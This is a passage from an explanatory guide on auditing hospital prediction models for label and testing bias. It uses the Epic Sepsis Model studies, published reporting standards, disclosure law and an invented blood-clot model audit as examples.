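Logging should start while the model runs silently. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent run of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records. A team that used the AUCs from past records as its baseline could mistake this drop for an effect of the launch.

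From these logs, the hospital can calculate testing rates and yields by flag each month. Most changes have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Change after launch | Possible problem | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More tests of flagged patients, with a falling yield | Alerts prompt tests in people at low risk | Doctors previously tested too few people |
| Fewer tests of unflagged patients | Doctors take the absence of an alert as reassurance | The earlier tests were unnecessary |
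| More diagnoses, but no more severe outcomes | Tests find mild or harmless disease | Early treatment prevents severe outcomes |
| A higher AUC from the same model | Alerts create the diagnoses that confirm them | The mix of patients has changed |
| A lower AUC from the same model | The model no longer fits the patients | Alerts prevent tests or complications |

Comparing the months before and after the launch often can't separate these explanations. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* found that lactate testing for suspected sepsis in American hospitals rose from 55.1% in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017. The trend did not change significantly when a national sepsis policy began midway through this period. A hospital that launched a sepsis model in those years could easily have credited the model with the rise.

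Comparing patients from the same period is safer. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) recommends comparing the outcomes of patients whose carers have access to the model with those of patients whose carers do not. If access is assigned at random, a difference in severe outcomes shows whether the model helps, regardless of its AUC.

The hospital should decide before launch which changes will trigger an investigation and which will stop the alerts. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting thresholds for both and advises against retraining the model until the cause of a change is known.

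## Auditing a model built by someone else

Many hospitals buy predictive models, often from the company that supplies their record system, and may never see the training data. An outside auditor can still learn a lot from the model's scores and a hospital's own records, as an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model showed.

### A sepsis model scored before doctors acted

Epic Systems, which makes health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model could identify patients with sepsis before doctors recognised the illness.

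Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for the disease. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier.

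| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the first blood culture order as the only cutoff, the AUC was 0.53, so the model ranked patients barely better than chance, if at all, when a warning would have been most useful. Its inputs included antibiotics, so treatment that a doctor had already started could raise the score.

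Doctors' suspicion explains at most part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of suspicion. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, but part of that drop must come from having less information earlier in the stay. Taking each patient's highest score may also have lowered both models' AUCs, because patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and so could have had longer to reach a high score.

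*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a reply from an Epic spokesperson, who pointed to hospitals that had used the model in other ways. They reported that patients had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. These results matter more to patients than an AUC, but they don't show that the model finds sepsis before doctors do, because an alert can also help by speeding up care that doctors are already considering. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

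Other evaluations of the first version were also unfavourable. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

### The second version

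In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system trains on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The study tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

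The new version did much better. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 using scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 using scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that defined a case, although the rate of recorded sepsis did not change.

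Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. The choice of patients affected the AUC even more. About two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, on which the model was trained, the AUC fell from 0.89 across all visits to 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

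Dutta and colleagues also repeated the Michigan check. Under Sepsis-3, stopping before the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but this is weak reassurance because they had dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or antibiotics. Stopping before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75. Stopping there is the harder test because lactate was the first sign of suspicion in nearly half of sepsis cases in the Michigan study.

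Even an early cutoff for counting a model's scores may be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A test that counts every score until the patient meets the definition therefore credits the model for predictions made when a doctor might already have been treating the patient.

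The result can also change depending on whether evaluators use one score per patient or every score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version of the sepsis model using each patient's highest score, and 0.62 using every score separately.

None of these checks repairs the labels, which still leave out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected.

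### What published standards ask

Two sets of guidelines cover most published prediction models. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, give reviewers 34 questions for judging how well researchers developed and tested a model. Four concern the outcome:

- Did the researchers define and assess it appropriately?
- Did they do so in a similar way for all participants?
- Did they assess it without using or knowing the predictors?
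- Was the time between measuring the predictors and the outcome appropriate?

These questions could expose diagnostic suspicion bias, but they don't mention untested patients, and a hurried reviewer could easily give the wrong answer. If only some patients had a scan, the right answer to the second question is "no", even if the assessment looks similar for everyone because software searched every record for the same diagnosis code. The software also assigned the labels without information about the patients' risk factors, but the doctors who decided whom to scan had that information. A further question, on whether the researchers handled missing data properly, may reveal nothing if they labelled untested patients negative, because no outcome then appears to be missing.

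*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what a paper about a prediction model should report. Authors should explain how and when they assessed the outcome, whether the method was consistent across sociodemographic groups, and what they did to keep assessors blind. They should also explain how they handled missing data and give the model's performance in key subgroups. The list helps an auditor find these facts, but a paper can meet it by clearly describing a poor method. The item on consistency also covers only sociodemographic groups, while diagnostic suspicion often follows diabetes, smoking or a previous illness.

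*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) presents a third instrument, which deals more directly with bias. An auditor using it checks whether the predicted outcome is a fair stand-in for patients' needs, whether developers measured it similarly across groups and settings, and whether inputs are missing more often for some groups. Wang and colleagues tried the checklist on four models that predict readmission to hospital within 30 days: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and the Johns Hopkins ACG model.

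LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and ACG all predict a return to hospital, which depends on access to care as well as on illness. They also all use information such as test results or medications, which patients with better access to care are more likely to have on record. Wang and colleagues found no study that had compared how any of the models performed across racial or socioeconomic groups, although hospitals had used them for years. They judged LACE and HOSPITAL the most likely to introduce bias and HATRIX the least, and they had the most unanswered questions about ACG.

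The pilot used published documents and an imaginary hospital and did not measure errors, so its ratings show where to look for bias but not how much there is. A poorly documented model may be rated "unclear" where a well-documented one is rated "concern", so an auditor shouldn't count missing information in a model's favour.

### Why equal accuracy across groups is not enough

Vendors often answer questions about bias with a table showing that a model is about equally accurate for men and women, or for Black and white patients. If the table measures accuracy against recorded diagnoses, it can hide a large difference between the groups.

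In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease. Doctors diagnose all 100 in group A but only the 50 with typical symptoms in group B. The model has learned to recognise those same symptoms. In group B, it flags 40 of the 50 diagnosed patients but only 5 of the 50 whom doctors missed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with a recorded diagnosis | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
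| Flagged patients without one | 90 of 900 | 95 of 950 |
| Sensitivity against recorded diagnoses | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity against recorded diagnoses | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 45% |
| True specificity | 90% | 90% |

The recorded figures match exactly, yet the model misses 20 ill patients in group A and 55 in group B. Of the patients it flags, 47% in group A have a recorded diagnosis, compared with 30% in group B. An auditor might conclude from this difference that the model raises too many false alarms in group B and recommend a higher threshold for that group, which would cause the model to miss even more ill patients there.

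The sepsis studies have the same limitation. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the rate of sepsis. But their definition required a culture and antibiotics, so the comparison left out patients whose sepsis went untreated. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and recorded sepsis was less common among Black patients (2.1% against 3.3%). The accuracy figures alone can't show whether unequal testing explains the difference in recorded sepsis. The matched comparison of emergency visits described earlier found only slightly fewer blood cultures among Black patients, so if doctors at Mass General Brigham behave similarly, unequal testing is unlikely to explain most of that difference.

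A gap in recorded accuracy is still worth investigating. To clear a model, though, the auditor needs outcomes that do not depend on which patients were suspected of having the disease, such as results from testing a random sample of previously untested patients.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software in the United States have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. These include the data the tool learned from, its known risks and how the developer validated it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that a new federal rule removes this "model card" requirement. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes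 effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes beyond disclosure. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including AI in many medical devices, to examine their training data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

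### The audit, step by step

A hospital that wants these facts should therefore make them a condition of the contract. It should first write down what it wants the model to do. It can then request these documents:

- the label rule, exactly as the developer's software applies it;
- the number of training patients who had the defining test, and its yield, by group and by hospital;
- a list of inputs that marks those that exist only because a clinician ordered, prescribed or wrote something;
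- validation results that state when the developer scored each patient;
- the dates of the training data, and whether doctors could see an earlier version's alerts at the time.

Once the auditor has the label rule, they can trace the labels as described earlier. The auditor will rarely find every answer in the documents, so the next step is to question the developer.

| Question | Worrying answer |
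|---|---|
| What label did untested patients get? | Negative, and nobody counted them |
| How accurate is the model before doctors suspect the disease? | Only figures for the whole stay exist |
| What happens to the score when a doctor orders the test? | It rises, even if the result is normal |
| Which patients did doctors almost never test? | Nobody has checked |
| What happened later to untested patients with high scores? | Nobody has followed them |

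The hospital can do the remaining checks with its own data:

1. Run the model silently and save every score with its time.
2. Measure accuracy using only scores from before the first sign of suspicion. Repeat this at a fixed time for everyone, such as six hours after arrival, so that patients who stay longer don't have more chances to get a high score.
3. Compare the result with a simple model that uses age, sex and vital signs, and with the orders-only model described earlier.
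4. Repeat the test with another accepted definition of the disease, and again without patients who are obviously well.
5. If the developer allows it, enter the same artificial patient twice, once with a test order and a normal result and once without. This shows directly whether the model responds to the order.
6. Compare testing rates, yields and later serious events at different levels of the score, and calculate bounds on the model's accuracy.

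The findings then determine whether the hospital should use the model, and how.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A model meant for early detection does no better than the simple model before doctors suspect the disease | Stop |
| Among untested patients, higher scores go with fewer serious events specific to the disease | Stop, unless the hospital finds an innocent explanation |
| The developer won't disclose the label rule, and local checks can't show what the model predicts | Stop |
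| The model works in one department but not in another | Use it only where it works |
| It ranks patients well but its estimated risks are wrong | Recalibrate it before anyone sees the percentages |
| Nobody knows how many cases it misses among untested patients | Never treat a low score as a reason to withhold a test |

### An invented model goes through the audit

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model that flags inpatients with unsuspected blood clots in the legs or lungs. The brochure reports an AUC of 0.88 and equal accuracy for men and women.

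The documents show that the label is a diagnosis code and that untested patients counted as negative. The inputs include orders for D-dimer, the blood test for clots. The vendor has no results from before such orders and has never followed up untested patients. The model may still be useful, so the hospital runs it silently for a year.

It stops the clock at the first D-dimer test, scan or treatment for a clot. It also counts untested patients who return within 90 days with a clot serious enough for admission.

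| | Surgical wards | Medical wards |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| AUC over the whole stay | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| AUC before doctors suspected a clot | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| AUC of the simple model at the same point | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Later clots, untested patients in the top tenth of scores | 20 of 1,300 (1.5%) | 12 of 2,000 (0.6%) |
| Later clots, other untested patients | 59 of 11,700 (0.5%) | 108 of 18,000 (0.6%) |

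The model's figures for the whole stay are almost identical on medical and surgical wards. But on medical wards, it predicts no better than the simple model before doctors become suspicious, and its high scores don't identify the untested patients who later return with clots. On surgical wards, it predicts better than the simple model, and later clots are three times as common among untested patients with high scores. These patients may have had closer follow-up, but the hospital counted only serious clots, which doctors are less likely to miss.

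Adding a D-dimer order with a normal result to the artificial patient's record raises the model's estimated risk from 2% to 7%. This is another fault, because a normal result should lower the estimate.

The hospital rejects the model for medical wards. On surgical wards it allows a limited trial in which doctors see alerts only before the first clot-related order, and staff may not cancel a scan because of a low score. The hospital gives no weight to the model's equal accuracy for men and women, because its doctors had scanned 15% of men and 12% of women at the same measured risk, so its records could be missing more clots in women than in men. To check, it offers a leg ultrasound to a random sample of unflagged surgical patients of both sexes. It counts only clots large enough to need treatment, to limit overdiagnosis.
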